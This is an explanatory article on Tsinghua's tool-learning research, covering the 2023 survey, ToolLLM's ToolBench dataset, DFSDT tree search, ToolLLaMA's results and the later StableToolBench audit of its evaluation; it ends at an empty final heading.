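# ToolLLM, ToolBench and "Tool Learning with Foundation Models": Tsinghua's research on teaching language models to use tools

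## What is tool learning, and what did the 2023 survey say about it?

Tool learning is the practice of getting a large AI model to choose and operate outside software, such as a search engine, a calculator or an airline's booking system, to carry out a person's instruction. The name comes from *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, a long survey by Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023). Most of them worked in or with the natural language processing group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, known as THUNLP, and they had co-authors at other Chinese and American universities and at two companies, Zhihu and ModelBest. Three months later, an overlapping team applied the idea in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses the survey's vocabulary. They built a dataset, ToolBench, on 16,464 real web services and trained an open model, ToolLLaMA, on it.

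### Models, APIs and prompts

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on very broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The foundation models discussed here are mostly language models, which continue a text a small piece at a time. On its own, a language model can only produce text. It can't look up today's weather, its knowledge becomes outdated after training, and it sometimes produces plausible falsehoods, which Qin and colleagues call unacceptable in settings such as financial transactions.

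An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or an action from another. A weather service's API might accept a city and a date and return temperature and wind speed. Qin and colleagues use the term loosely, for any function that can take a model's output as its input. A language model can write an API request if the request is a line of text. An ordinary program wrapped around the model detects the request, runs it, and adds the reply to the model's input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an API as just another language for a model to learn.

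The two broad ways to teach a model to use a tool are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the model's input. A zero-shot prompt describes the tool and gives the model a task. For example, it might describe a function called forecast_weather, which takes a city and a number of days from now, and the task might be to use it to find next week's average temperature in Beijing. A few-shot prompt also includes worked examples, such as the exact call that answers a question about tomorrow's temperature in Shanghai. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of tool use, which changes the model itself.

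Prompting and fine-tuning both have drawbacks. A prompt is easy to rewrite when a tool changes, but weaker models follow prompts badly, and the descriptions of a large tool collection will not fit into the limited text a model can read at once. A fine-tuned model can work without the descriptions, but someone has to produce training examples, and new ones whenever the tools change. Qin and colleagues also suggest retrieving a small set of suitable tools before the model starts work, and ToolLLM later combined this step with fine-tuning.

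Both works discuss ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a short "thought" about what to do, then an action such as a search. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to write its next thought. ReAct follows a single path to the end, which Qin and colleagues criticised in the ToolLLM paper because one bad call can spoil everything after it.

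### A framework with five parts

Qin and colleagues describe every tool-using system in the same terms. The tool set holds the available tools. The environment is the real or simulated world where those tools run. Simulation is cheaper, but a model may learn habits there that fail in the real world. The controller, usually a foundation model, decides what to do. The user sends the instruction and can comment along the way. The perceiver turns the user's comments and the tools' output into a form the controller can read. In the simplest systems, it just joins them into one piece of text.

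At step t the environment returns feedback eₜ, and the user may add feedback fₜ. The perceiver condenses the two into a summary xₜ. The controller then generates a plan aₜ with probability

p(aₜ | xₜ, Hₜ, q)

where q is the user's instruction and Hₜ is the record of all summaries and plans from step 0 to step t − 1. In words, the formula gives the chance that the controller does this next, given the request, the story so far and the latest news. Take away the feedback, Qin and colleagues point out, and what remains is ordinary language modelling, in which a model predicts text from earlier text.

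They then split the distribution over the tools Tᵢ in the tool set:

p(aₜ | xₜ, Hₜ, q) = Σᵢ p(aₜ | Tᵢ, xₜ, Hₜ, q) × p(Tᵢ | xₜ, Hₜ, q)

The term p(Tᵢ | xₜ, Hₜ, q) is the probability of choosing tool Tᵢ, and p(aₜ | Tᵢ, xₜ, Hₜ, q) is the probability of taking action aₜ with that tool. This decomposition is the law of total probability, which holds for any such distribution, so no new algorithm follows from it. It is still useful for separating failures to choose the right tool from failures to use it correctly, such as filling in the wrong date.

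Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes "I want to book a flight to Beijing next week". The controller first works out the goal (a reservation), the destination and the travel time. It then selects the airline reservation system (the tool-choosing term of the formula) and enters Beijing and next week's dates (the acting term). The environment runs the request, and the perceiver passes the result back to the controller.

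If there are no flights that week, the next summary includes that result and the history includes the failed attempt. The controller's distribution over actions is conditioned on both, so it changes, and a competent controller should put little probability on sending the same request again. Qin and colleagues ask that it reason about the situation and generate an alternative plan. It might try the following week or ask the user to choose, in which case the answer would arrive as the feedback f. The formula doesn't determine which of these is better. The rounds continue until the controller finishes the task.

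Yankai Lin, a co-author of the survey, kept the framework's controller, tool set, environment and perceiver in a follow-up, *Challenges and Advances in Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Lin, 2024). He also added memory management, which makes sense because the history Hₜ grows with every round. *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead organises the subject by stages of work, which its publisher, Frontiers Journals (2026), lists as task planning, tool selection, tool calling and response generation.

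### Planning before or during the work

In the flight example, the controller gets the result that no flights are available before it does anything else. Other systems instead use what Qin and colleagues call introspective reasoning, in which the model writes its whole plan without seeing any intermediate result. Their main example is Program-Aided Language Models, a 2022 system in which the model writes a Python program for a maths problem and the Python interpreter computes the answer. This suits arithmetic, where outside events are unlikely to disrupt the plan. It suits travel much less well, because a model following a plan to book a flight and then a hotel would book the hotel even if no flight was available. SayCan, a robot-control system, reduces the problem by estimating in advance how likely each action is to succeed.

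In extrospective reasoning, the model plans one step at a time, using the result of each step to decide the next. ReAct works this way, as does LLM-Planner, which makes a new plan when a household task goes wrong. Qin and colleagues consider extrospective reasoning better suited to complex tasks, though more complicated to set up. They also found that most systems until then either took many steps with one tool or chose among many tools for a single step. Few did both, which was ToolLLM's aim.

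### Learning from demonstrations and from feedback

Training can start from recorded examples of good tool use, each of which pairs an instruction q with an expert's sequence of actions a*. Training adjusts the controller's parameters to maximise the probability it assigns to the expert's actions, which is the product over all steps of p(a*ₜ | xₜ, Hₜ, q), averaged over the examples. This method, called behaviour cloning, assumes that the expert's actions were optimal or nearly so. For WebGPT, for example, OpenAI recorded people searching the web through a purpose-built interface to Bing, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to copy them.

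Human recordings are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer of them. One team trained a model on a small labelled sample to guess which action a Minecraft player was taking at each moment of a video, then trained a stronger model on the guesses. Toolformer needs even less human data. The model generates its own training examples from a handful written by humans, a filter removes the noisy ones, and the model trains on the rest. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. ToolLLM also reduces the need for human recordings, by using ChatGPT instead of a human demonstrator.

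The alternative is to let the controller act and train it on scores for its actions. Training maximises the expected reward over the action sequences the controller produces, so it may find a solution that no demonstrator used. The reward can come from the environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a hand-written formula scores how closely the controller's purchase matches the one a human made. The reward can also come from people, through ratings or through signs such as which link they click. Because human ratings are slow and costly to collect, developers often train a second model to imitate the raters and use its scores as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Qin and colleagues warn that this model learns the raters' biases as well as their preferences, and that ratings for one task transfer poorly to another.

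### One interface for many tools

No one can train a model on every tool separately, so Qin and colleagues want tools to share a common interface that would let a model apply what it learns from one tool to others. They describe three candidate interfaces.

A semantic interface uses a fixed phrase as a trigger. When a ReAct model writes "Action: Search", the surrounding program runs a search. This is easy to build, but somebody has to define each phrase by hand, and a model that gets the wording slightly wrong triggers the wrong action or none. A graphical interface has the model move a mouse and press keys as a person would. Software for humans already works this way, though in 2023 the available test environments allowed only a limited range of mouse and keyboard actions. A programming interface has the model write code, which can include loops and conditions and call an API in a single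 line. Qin and colleagues tie the choice of interface to the model. They match text models with semantic interfaces, models that also handle images with graphical ones, and code models with programming ones.

Their own software is called BMTools. Its documentation, OpenBMB's *BMTools* (2023), presents it as an attempt at an open academic version of ChatGPT Plugins, OpenAI's 2023 add-ons for ChatGPT. A developer writes a Python function and registers it, and the software converts it into the plugin format. The model reads the names and descriptions of the tool and its functions, which is why much of the advice to developers is about wording. For example, OpenBMB recommends writing error messages that suggest what to do next, such as retrying. BMTools can also run several tools together by treating each one as a single API that receives a question, calls its own functions and returns an answer.

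### The experiment on 18 tools

Qin and colleagues posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv on 17 April 2023 and revised it in June 2023 and August 2024. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* then published it. The April 2023 version tests 17 tools. The final version adds a database tool but leaves the other 17 sets of results unchanged, so the figures describe models from early 2023 despite the later publication date.

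Those models are text-davinci-003, an OpenAI text model from late 2022, and ChatGPT. Qin and colleagues tried both with zero-shot and few-shot prompts on every tool. They also ran the models without the tool when the task could be done that way. For about a third of the tools, they used existing test sets. For most of the others, they wrote a few sample questions, had ChatGPT generate more, and removed the poor ones by hand. Human judges then decided whether the model had made the right API calls and reached a reasonable result. The test sets are small, ranging from ten 3D-modelling tasks to 266 maths problems, and the measures differ. The slide-making score, for example, is the share of tasks in which the calls run without errors, and it doesn't measure the quality of the slides.

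Giving the models a few examples, rather than only a description of the tool, raised their scores in 31 of 36 comparisons across all the tools. On 100 weather questions, text-davinci-003 rose from 39 to 99 and ChatGPT from 92 to 99. Online shopping was an exception for both models, with ChatGPT falling from 42.0 to 35.9.

The harder question is whether the tool helps at all, and only six of the 18 tools have an unaided score to compare with.

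| Tool (number of test questions) | text-davinci-003: no tool / zero-shot / few-shot | ChatGPT: no tool / zero-shot / few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Translator (200) | 49.1 / 49.7 / 54.0 | 38.2 / 38.6 / 45.5 |
| Calculator (266) | 85.3 / 81.6 / 92.5 | 91.7 / 74.1 / 92.5 |
| Table processing (117) | 54.8 / 60.7 / 85.2 | 60.9 / 73.0 / 92.2 |
| Search engine (30) | 50.0 / 50.0 / 66.7 | 50.0 / 43.3 / 63.3 |
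| Wikipedia (200) | 33.5 / 28.5 / 35.5 | 34.5 / 8.5 / 19.0 |
| Chemical properties (100) | 35.0 / 55.5 / 73.5 | 46.5 / 67.0 / 81.0 |

When models were given only a description of a tool, using it lowered their scores in five of the twelve comparisons. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, ChatGPT scored 91.7 unaided and 74.1 with a calculator. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this pattern, but they also write that few-shot tool use, in which the model is shown examples, "still consistently yields superior performance" over no tool. Their own table contradicts this. ChatGPT answered 34.5% of the Wikipedia questions correctly unaided and 19.0% with the tool and examples, which is 31 fewer correct answers out of 200. The claim of consistent improvement was in the paper's first version and remained in both revisions.

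It would have been accurate to say that tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, which is still a decent record. But some of the gains are much more convincing than others. The calculator raised ChatGPT's score from 91.7 to 92.5, a difference of about two problems. The search-engine gains come from four or five questions out of 30. The large, believable improvements are in table processing and chemistry, where the tool does something the model clearly does badly on its own.

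ChatGPT also did not outperform the older model overall. With few-shot prompts, text-davinci-003 scored higher on eight tools, ChatGPT scored higher on five, and they tied on five. Qin and colleagues suggest that RLHF had eroded some of ChatGPT's skills and that ChatGPT might be a much smaller model, but their experiment tested neither explanation.

Both models did badly on knowledge graphs, databases of linked facts that the model had to query in a specialised language. Even with examples, text-davinci-003 scored 46.9 and ChatGPT 14.1. Scores for Wikipedia, online shopping and 3D modelling also stayed low. Qin and colleagues suspect that a handful of examples cannot teach a model to use such tools, especially when it has to write executable code inside the request, and they conclude that models need training on tools. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment used only prompting and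 had no trained model for comparison, which ToolLLM later provided.

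## How does ToolLLM train an open model to call 16,000 APIs?

In mid-2023, open models, which anyone can download and adapt, had the greatest need for training on tools. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could already call APIs, but OpenAI kept their inner workings private. Qin and colleagues tested Vicuna and Alpaca, two open chat models that other groups had built from Meta's LLaMA, on the ToolBench test instructions, and neither model completed a single one. They attribute this to training data that focused on conversation and contained little about tools. The format of the models' output may partly explain the score, since a model that never writes a valid request can't complete any instruction.

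Earlier training sets were small, and some were artificial. APIBench covered 1,645 APIs, but its makers never ran any of them. ToolLLM's dataset, ToolBench, has 469,585 real API calls. Of the four earlier datasets the paper compares it with, the one with the most real calls had 3,926. That dataset is also named ToolBench, but the two are unrelated.

### Collecting the APIs

RapidAPI is an online marketplace where developers publish APIs. Each tool it lists is usually a bundle of APIs. A film tool, for example, might have one API that searches by title and another that lists genres. RapidAPI sorts its tools into 49 broad categories, such as sports and finance, and into more than 500 narrower collections, such as database APIs.

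Qin and colleagues downloaded the documentation of every API they could find. The documentation for the title search lists a title and a country as required inputs, and the choice of films or series as an optional one. It also includes sample code and an example reply. A model has to rely on this documentation to use an API it has not encountered before, so the quality of the documentation matters a great deal.

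The team first downloaded 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs. They then called the APIs and removed any that didn't work, were consistently slow, or returned useless output such as error messages or the source code of a web page. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs.

Losses on this scale seem to be normal. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, built a later dataset from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. They kept 495 of about 2,800 servers, after removing those that they couldn't reach remotely, that needed outside credentials or that had faulty tools. A filter like this also only shows which services worked when they were tested. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Flow*, describe web APIs like those on RapidAPI as often unstable, and give this as a reason for moving to MCP.

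### Writing the instructions

To build the dataset, Qin and colleagues started with the APIs rather than with things people might want. They sampled a few APIs, gave ChatGPT the documentation, and asked it to invent instructions that would need them.

The ToolLLM team wanted varied instructions that often called for several tools. Sampling the APIs first let them cover every API, including obscure ones that nobody would think of. They also didn't have to search through 16,464 APIs for each instruction, because ChatGPT named the relevant APIs as it wrote. The team then used those names as labels to train the API retriever. Wang and colleagues also started from the tools when they built *MCP-Flow*, so that each instruction would come with a correct label.

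Random sampling works for one tool at a time but not for several, because most tools on RapidAPI have nothing to do with each other. For multi-tool instructions, the team therefore picked two to five tools from the same category or collection, and at most three APIs from each. This produced three types of instruction:

- I1, which uses a single tool (87,413 instructions)
- I2, which uses several tools from one category (84,815)
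- I3, which uses several tools from one collection (25,251)

Each request to ChatGPT asked for ten instructions and included three examples, chosen at random from a set that human experts had written. Seven of the ten instructions had to be very specific, and the other three had to be long and complicated. ChatGPT had to make up any details the APIs required, such as a street address or a company name, and could not say which API to use.

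In one sample instruction in the prompt, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for it, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in downtown Houston. Such unlikely combinations are hard to avoid when ChatGPT has to write one request that uses three given tools.

Qin and colleagues describe only one filter at this stage, which removed instructions for which ChatGPT had listed APIs outside the sample. Wang and colleagues also discarded instructions worded too much like the tool's description, since these make the choice of tool trivial.

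### Searching for solutions

ChatGPT then tried to carry out the instructions it had written, using the real APIs. Like the survey's controller, it chose each action based on the instruction and the record so far. Each action consisted of a short thought, the name of an API and the parameters to send. The team entered each sampled API as a function in ChatGPT's function-calling feature, which accepts a list of functions and returns structured requests to use them.

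ToolLLM adds two functions of its own. The model calls "Finish with Final Answer" to end the attempt and give the user an answer, and "Finish by Giving Up" when it can get no further.

In early trials with ReAct, even GPT-4 often failed to find a solution, because a model could get stuck repeating a bad call or start calling APIs that didn't exist. Qin and colleagues replaced the single path with a tree, in a method they named the depth-first search-based decision tree, or DFSDT. It works as follows:

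1. ChatGPT writes one action, and the surrounding program runs the call. The action and its reply form a node of the tree.
2. ChatGPT continues from the newest node, so the path gets longer before the tree gets wider.
3. If ChatGPT finishes with an answer, the search stops.
4. If ChatGPT gives up, the program goes back to an earlier node and asks for a new action there. The prompt lists the actions ChatGPT has already tried from that node and tells it to choose something different.

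Going back restores the text that ChatGPT reads, though it can't reverse anything a call has already done in the outside world.

In one example from the paper, a user wants to give a birthday surprise to a friend whose favourite actress is Hailee Steinfeld. ChatGPT first looks up the actress by calling the function get_extra_character_details with her name. The paper shows two possible replies, one useful and the other an error because the server is unavailable.

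Suppose the error comes first. With ReAct, ChatGPT has to continue from the error and may well call the dead server again. With DFSDT, it can abandon that branch. The program then returns to the point before the call, shows ChatGPT the failed action and prompts it for a different one. If the new call works, ChatGPT might receive Steinfeld's age and a list of her recent films, including *Spider-Man: Across the Spider-Verse*. It can then give the answer in the paper, that Steinfeld voiced Spider-Woman in that film and the friend would probably like a Spider-Woman mask.

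The search is depth-first because the team needed only one working path per instruction. A breadth-first search would extend many branches a step at a time, which would cost more because OpenAI charged for every step.

Standard depth-first search would also have required many language model calls. At each step, it generates several possible next actions, ranks them and follows the best. If a language model ranks them by comparing two at a time, sorting n actions takes on the order of n log n calls. Sorting four actions, for example, can take five comparisons, and the search must do this at every step before moving on.

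Qin and colleagues noticed that the highest-ranked action was usually the one ChatGPT had generated first, though they give no figures for this. They therefore dropped the ranking and used pre-order traversal, in which the program follows each action as soon as ChatGPT generates it and requests an alternative only after a failure. On an easy instruction, where the model never gives up, DFSDT takes the same steps as ReAct and uses the same number of model calls.

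### Was the tree worth the money?

DFSDT makes more calls than ReAct on hard instructions, so some of its advantage could come from having more attempts. To account for this, Qin and colleagues tested a third method, ReACT@N, which repeats ReAct until it has cost as much as DFSDT and passes if any run succeeds. All three methods used ChatGPT. The scores are pass rates, the percentage of instructions that ToolLLM's automatic judge counted as completed.

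| Instructions | ReAct | Repeated ReAct (same cost as DFSDT) | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1: one tool | 37.8 | 49.4 | 58.0 |
| I2: several tools, one category | 40.6 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| I3: several tools, one collection | 27.6 | 34.6 | 62.8 |
| Average | 35.3 | 44.5 | 63.8 |

DFSDT beats a single run of ReAct by 28.5 points. Extra attempts account for about nine of these points but don't explain the other 19. The advantage over repeated ReAct is much larger for I3 (28 points) than for I1 (9 points). This makes sense because a long task has more places to go wrong, and DFSDT can keep the steps that worked, while ReAct has to start again after each failure.

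This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it is less clear which part accounts for the improvement. DFSDT's prompt also includes what has already failed and instructs the model to try something new. The repeated runs of ReAct, as the paper describes them, had no such prompt. Adding a list of past failures to ReAct might have closed some of the gap.

Qin and colleagues also conclude that DFSDT solves instructions that ReAct can't, no matter how many times ReAct runs. Their test can't show this, because it stopped ReAct when the budget ran out.

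Whether DFSDT saves money, as ToolLLM claims, depends on what it is compared with. Only successful solutions went into the dataset, so at equal cost DFSDT yields about 43% more training examples than repeated ReAct on the same instructions. But instructions were cheap to produce, and running ReAct once on more of them might have yielded more examples for the money, depending on how much more DFSDT costs than a single run, which the paper doesn't report. Single runs would also have filled the dataset with easy examples, which is a decent reason to prefer DFSDT anyway.

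The extra calls are still a drawback when the method is used. *Divide-Then-Aggregate* (2025) criticises the long sequences of calls that DFSDT's backtracking produces, and proposes running tool calls in parallel.

The team ran DFSDT on all of the nearly 200,000 instructions and kept 126,486 pairs of an instruction and a successful solution, or about 64%. ToolBench therefore over-represents tasks that ChatGPT could do. ChatGPT also wrote every instruction and every solution, so the whole dataset reflects its biases. For *TOUCAN*, Xu and colleagues used five models to write tasks and three to solve them, partly to avoid the bias of any single model. Their dataset has 1.5 million solutions.

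### Finding the right APIs

During data construction, ChatGPT saw only the handful of APIs in each sample. A real user would not supply such a list, so Qin and colleagues trained a small separate model, the API retriever, to pick a few candidate APIs.

The retriever builds on BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018. It converts the instruction into a list of numbers called an embedding, does the same for each API's documentation, and ranks the APIs by how similar their embeddings are to the instruction's. Training moves each instruction's embedding closer to those of the APIs that ChatGPT had labelled relevant and further from those of a few other APIs.

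They scored the rankings with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant results near the top. For the first k results,

DCG@k = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to k

where relᵢ is 1 if the API in position i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. NDCG@k divides this by the highest DCG@k that any ordering could achieve. If an instruction has two relevant APIs and they come first and third, DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal order would score about 1.63, so NDCG is 0.92, or 92 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. NDCG@1 is simpler, since it is just the percentage of instructions for which the top result is relevant.

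The retriever's average NDCG@1 was 78.0, compared with 49.6 for OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and 18.5 for BM25, an older formula that matches words. BM25's low score isn't surprising, because ChatGPT was told not to name the APIs in the instructions it wrote. All three methods scored lowest on I2 instructions, where the retriever's score fell to 68.2.

The comparison favours the retriever because, unlike the other two, it was trained on the same kind of instructions and labels as those in the test. Later work suggests that much of its advantage is limited to ToolBench. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tested the same retriever on BFCL, a widely used tool-calling benchmark, and reports that it generalises poorly to other tasks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, combined more than 30 datasets into a harder test with about 43,000 tools.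 Given only the user's request, the best embedding model they tried reached an NDCG@10 of 33.8. COLT, a retriever other researchers had trained specifically for tools, scored 19.3, below BM25.

The retriever's mistakes matter only if they stop the main model from finishing the task. When Qin and colleagues gave ToolLLaMA the retriever's top five APIs instead of the original sample, its pass rate rose very slightly. They think the retriever sometimes found better APIs than the ones ChatGPT had started from, which is plausible because the marketplace has many near-duplicates. Shi and colleagues found the opposite with other retrievers. On ToolBench's single-tool instructions, GPT-3.5's pass rate fell by 11.4 percentage points, to 50.6%, when its APIs came from bge-large, a general-purpose retriever. The two results are compatible because bge-large had not been trained on ToolBench. They suggest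 that retrieval works well when the retriever has been trained on the same collection of tools, and that a developer with a different collection should expect to retrain it.

### Training ToolLLaMA

ToolLLM uses this data to train LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The model could originally read at most 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) at once, which was too few because a single API reply can be very long. Qin and colleagues doubled the limit to 8,192 with positional interpolation. The model tracks word order by numbering each token's position, and this technique halves the numbers so that a text twice as long fits into the range used in the model's original training.

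ToolLLM also shortened long API replies. For each API, ChatGPT looked at one example reply and marked the fields that didn't matter. If a reply exceeded 1,024 tokens, the program deleted those fields, and if the result was still too long, it kept only the first 1,024 tokens. Human reviewers judged that the important information was kept.

The fine-tuning was ordinary behaviour cloning, in the survey's sense, with ChatGPT as the expert. Each training example is a conversation with many rounds, in which the model learns to write the next thought and API call. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how ChatGPT processes its list of functions, so the team put the API documentation into the prompt as text. They went through the data twice, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 examples, and kept the version that did best on a separate development set.

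For each request, the retriever selects five of the 16,464 APIs, and their documentation goes into the prompt. ToolLLaMA makes its calls from that documentation, so it doesn't need to have memorised the APIs. A developer can add a new API by supplying its documentation, without further training. ToolLLaMA can run with either ReAct or DFSDT, because a successful path through DFSDT's tree looks just like a ReAct path without errors.

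## How good was ToolLLaMA, and do the results hold up?

Qin and colleagues report that ToolLLaMA, using DFSDT, passed an average of 66.7% of its test instructions. With the same search method, ChatGPT, which had written the training data, passed 64.8%, and GPT-4 passed 71.1%. ToolLLaMA's score is strong for an open model with seven billion parameters, and it is why the researchers describe the model as comparable to ChatGPT.

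The result depends heavily on the search method. With a single ReAct path, the pass rate was 29.0% for ToolLLaMA, 40.2% for ChatGPT and 57.2% for GPT-4. With DFSDT, ChatGPT also kept a small lead on win rate, which is how often ToolLLM's automatic judge preferred a method's solution to the one from ChatGPT with ReAct. Counting each tie as half a win, ChatGPT won 64.3% and ToolLLaMA won 60.0%.

### Tools it had never seen

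A model that had only memorised its training APIs would be of little use, so the team tested ToolLLaMA at three levels of novelty:

- new instructions for tools in the training data
- new tools from categories in the training data
- new tools from categories that the training data left out

On single-tool instructions, the pass rate of ToolLLaMA with DFSDT rose from 57.0% to 61.0% and then 62.0% as the tools became less familiar. The three groups contain different tasks, and those for the familiar tools may have been harder, since ChatGPT also did worst on them (54.5%, against 65.0% and 60.5%). But ToolLLaMA stayed within four points of ChatGPT in every group, which is decent evidence that it was working from the documentation.

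All of these tools came from RapidAPI, and their documentation shared one format. As a harder test, Qin and colleagues tried ToolLLaMA on APIBench, which involves choosing and calling a suitable machine-learning model from one of three online collections. They compared it with Gorilla, a LLaMA model of the same size that APIBench's makers had trained on their own data. The scores below are the percentage of calls whose code structure matched the reference answer when every model received the correct API.

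| Model | HuggingFace | TorchHub | TensorHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 88.8 | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| Gorilla, trained with retrieved documentation | 89.3 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Gorilla, trained without it | 44.4 | 59.1 | 83.2 |

The better version of Gorilla led on all three collections, though barely on HuggingFace. ToolLLaMA also invented APIs more often, in 14.1% of TorchHub answers compared with Gorilla's 7.0%. When the models relied on a retriever, ToolLLaMA scored slightly higher on two collections, but it used ToolLLM's trained retriever while Gorilla used BM25, so the retriever may explain its lead. The paper's description of ToolLLaMA as "on par with Gorilla" is a bit generous, but the result is still good for a model with no APIBench training.

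### What counts as a pass?

Unlike APIBench, ToolBench has no reference answers, because many different sequences of calls can satisfy one instruction and the data behind the APIs keeps changing. Qin and colleagues therefore built ToolEval, which has ChatGPT judge each solution at least four times and takes the majority verdict.

The judge decides whether the instruction was solvable with the tools provided and whether the answer solved it. For a solvable instruction, a complete answer passes, and so does giving up or refusing if the model has tried all the APIs and received nothing useful. Giving up after a few calls fails. For an unsolvable instruction, such as one with an invalid email address, giving up or refusing always passes, while falsely reporting success fails.

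This is somewhat reasonable, because a model can't fix a dead server and an honest refusal is better than a made-up answer. But it means the pass rate isn't the share of users who got what they asked for, and a wrong guess about whether a task is solvable can turn a failure into a pass.

For the win rate, a passing solution automatically beats a failing one. If both pass or both fail, the judge compares them on criteria such as how informative the answer is and how honestly it describes what happened. Another criterion favours solutions that tried more potentially useful APIs, which probably helps DFSDT.

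To check ToolEval's judgments, Qin and colleagues had people label solutions to 300 instructions per method. ToolEval's judgments matched the human labels on 87.1% of passes and 80.3% of wins. The researchers also found that human experts often disagreed about which solution was better, and wrote that "there is still a long way to go for a fair evaluation".

### The audit

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran part of the evaluation some months later and got lower scores. Four of the nine researchers had also worked on ToolLLM, including Yujia Qin, who led that project, so the review was unlikely to be hostile. On new single-tool instructions for familiar tools, ToolLLaMA with tree search fell from 57.0% to 34.0%, while ChatGPT with tree search fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%.

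Many of the APIs had stopped working. When Guo and colleagues sent test calls to all 16,464, only 44.4% succeeded. The failure rate overstates how fast web services disappear, because 4,247 of the failures, about a quarter of all the APIs, were parsing errors caused by mistakes in ToolBench's processed documentation, which Guo's team fixed. Most of the other failing APIs had connection problems, had changed their parameters, no longer existed or refused authorisation. A year later, in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the unavailable tools from the test set's 3,225 by hand and kept 212 test cases in which every tool worked.

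Broken APIs can't be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT had to use the same ones. ToolLLaMA may have been worse at coping with errors. *CriticTool* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models recover from failed tool calls, and ToolLLaMA scored below 4 out of 100 on every measure. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored 58.04 overall. The researchers attribute ToolLLaMA's low scores to narrow fine-tuning, which they think damaged its ability to follow other instructions. If so, ToolLLaMA may have failed partly because the test's format was unfamiliar, and its scores are weaker evidence of how well it handles errors.

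The judge was a bigger problem than the APIs. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, six times on the same 200 instructions, three times with a single path and three times with tree search.

| Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, run 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
| Single path, run 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Single path, run 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
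| Tree search, run 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Tree search, run 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Tree search, run 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

In the first run of each method, the single path solved 19 tasks and tree search solved 17, according to the judge. Yet tree search's pass rate was 17.5 points higher, with 101 passes compared with 66.

The difference comes mostly from the unsolvable tasks. As Guo and colleagues describe the scoring, a task judged unsolvable counts as a pass whatever the answer, which is even looser than the rules in the ToolLLM paper. The number of such tasks rose from 23 to 68, and those 45 additional passes are more than enough to cover the 35 that tree search gained. But the tasks were identical in both runs, so the number shouldn't have changed at all. (The labels don't account for every pass. By the stated rules, the first single-path run could have earned at most 62.)

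Across all three runs, tree search succeeded in 59 of 600 attempts and the single path in 55. Most of the apparent advantage on this group of instructions came from the judge's inconsistent assessments of the tasks.

Human annotators then checked a sample of the judge's decisions. GPT-3.5 was right 65% of the time about whether a task was solvable, 68% about whether an answer solved it, and 56% about which of two solutions was better, where random guessing would score about 50%. These rates are much lower than the agreement rates in the ToolLLM paper, but the two checks used different samples and asked somewhat different questions. The 68% and 56% figures are also based on only 50 questions each.

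### What survived

StableToolBench replaces the parts of ToolBench that kept changing. When a model calls an API, the system first looks for a stored reply to the same call. If there isn't one, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a reply from the documentation and up to five real examples. Three language models voted on which of the 1,100 test tasks were solvable, leaving a fixed set of 765. GPT-4 Turbo then judges only whether the answer solves the task, so a model gets no credit for a task the judge decides is impossible.

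This gives a solvable pass rate, shown here beside the original averages. The two sets of scores use different tasks and judges, so models are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Single path, original | Single path, revised | Tree search, original | Tree search, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 40.2 | 46.6 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 71.1 | 58.5 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 33.9 | 66.7 | 46.6 |

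Tree search still helps every model a lot, but ToolLLaMA no longer matches ChatGPT. With tree search, it trails by 16 points and only equals GPT-3.5's single-path score. Training taught an open model to use tools, which Vicuna and Alpaca couldn't do at all on the original test, but didn't make it as good as its teacher.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, found a similar benefit from tree search without using a language model as the judge. They had three experts pick the correct tools for each task, and counted a success when the model used all of them. On the instruction group used in the audit's six runs, DFSDT raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 54.0% to 69.5%, but used about two and a half times as many tokens. This measure has its own bias, because a method that tries more tools is more likely to use the required ones.

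The extra cost matters because ToolLLM's best argument for DFSDT was that it beat repeated runs of ReAct at equal cost. The same unreliable judge scored that comparison, and StableToolBench doesn't repeat it. Tree search clearly helps, but whether it beats spending the same money on more ReAct runs is much less certain.

### How far to trust the revision

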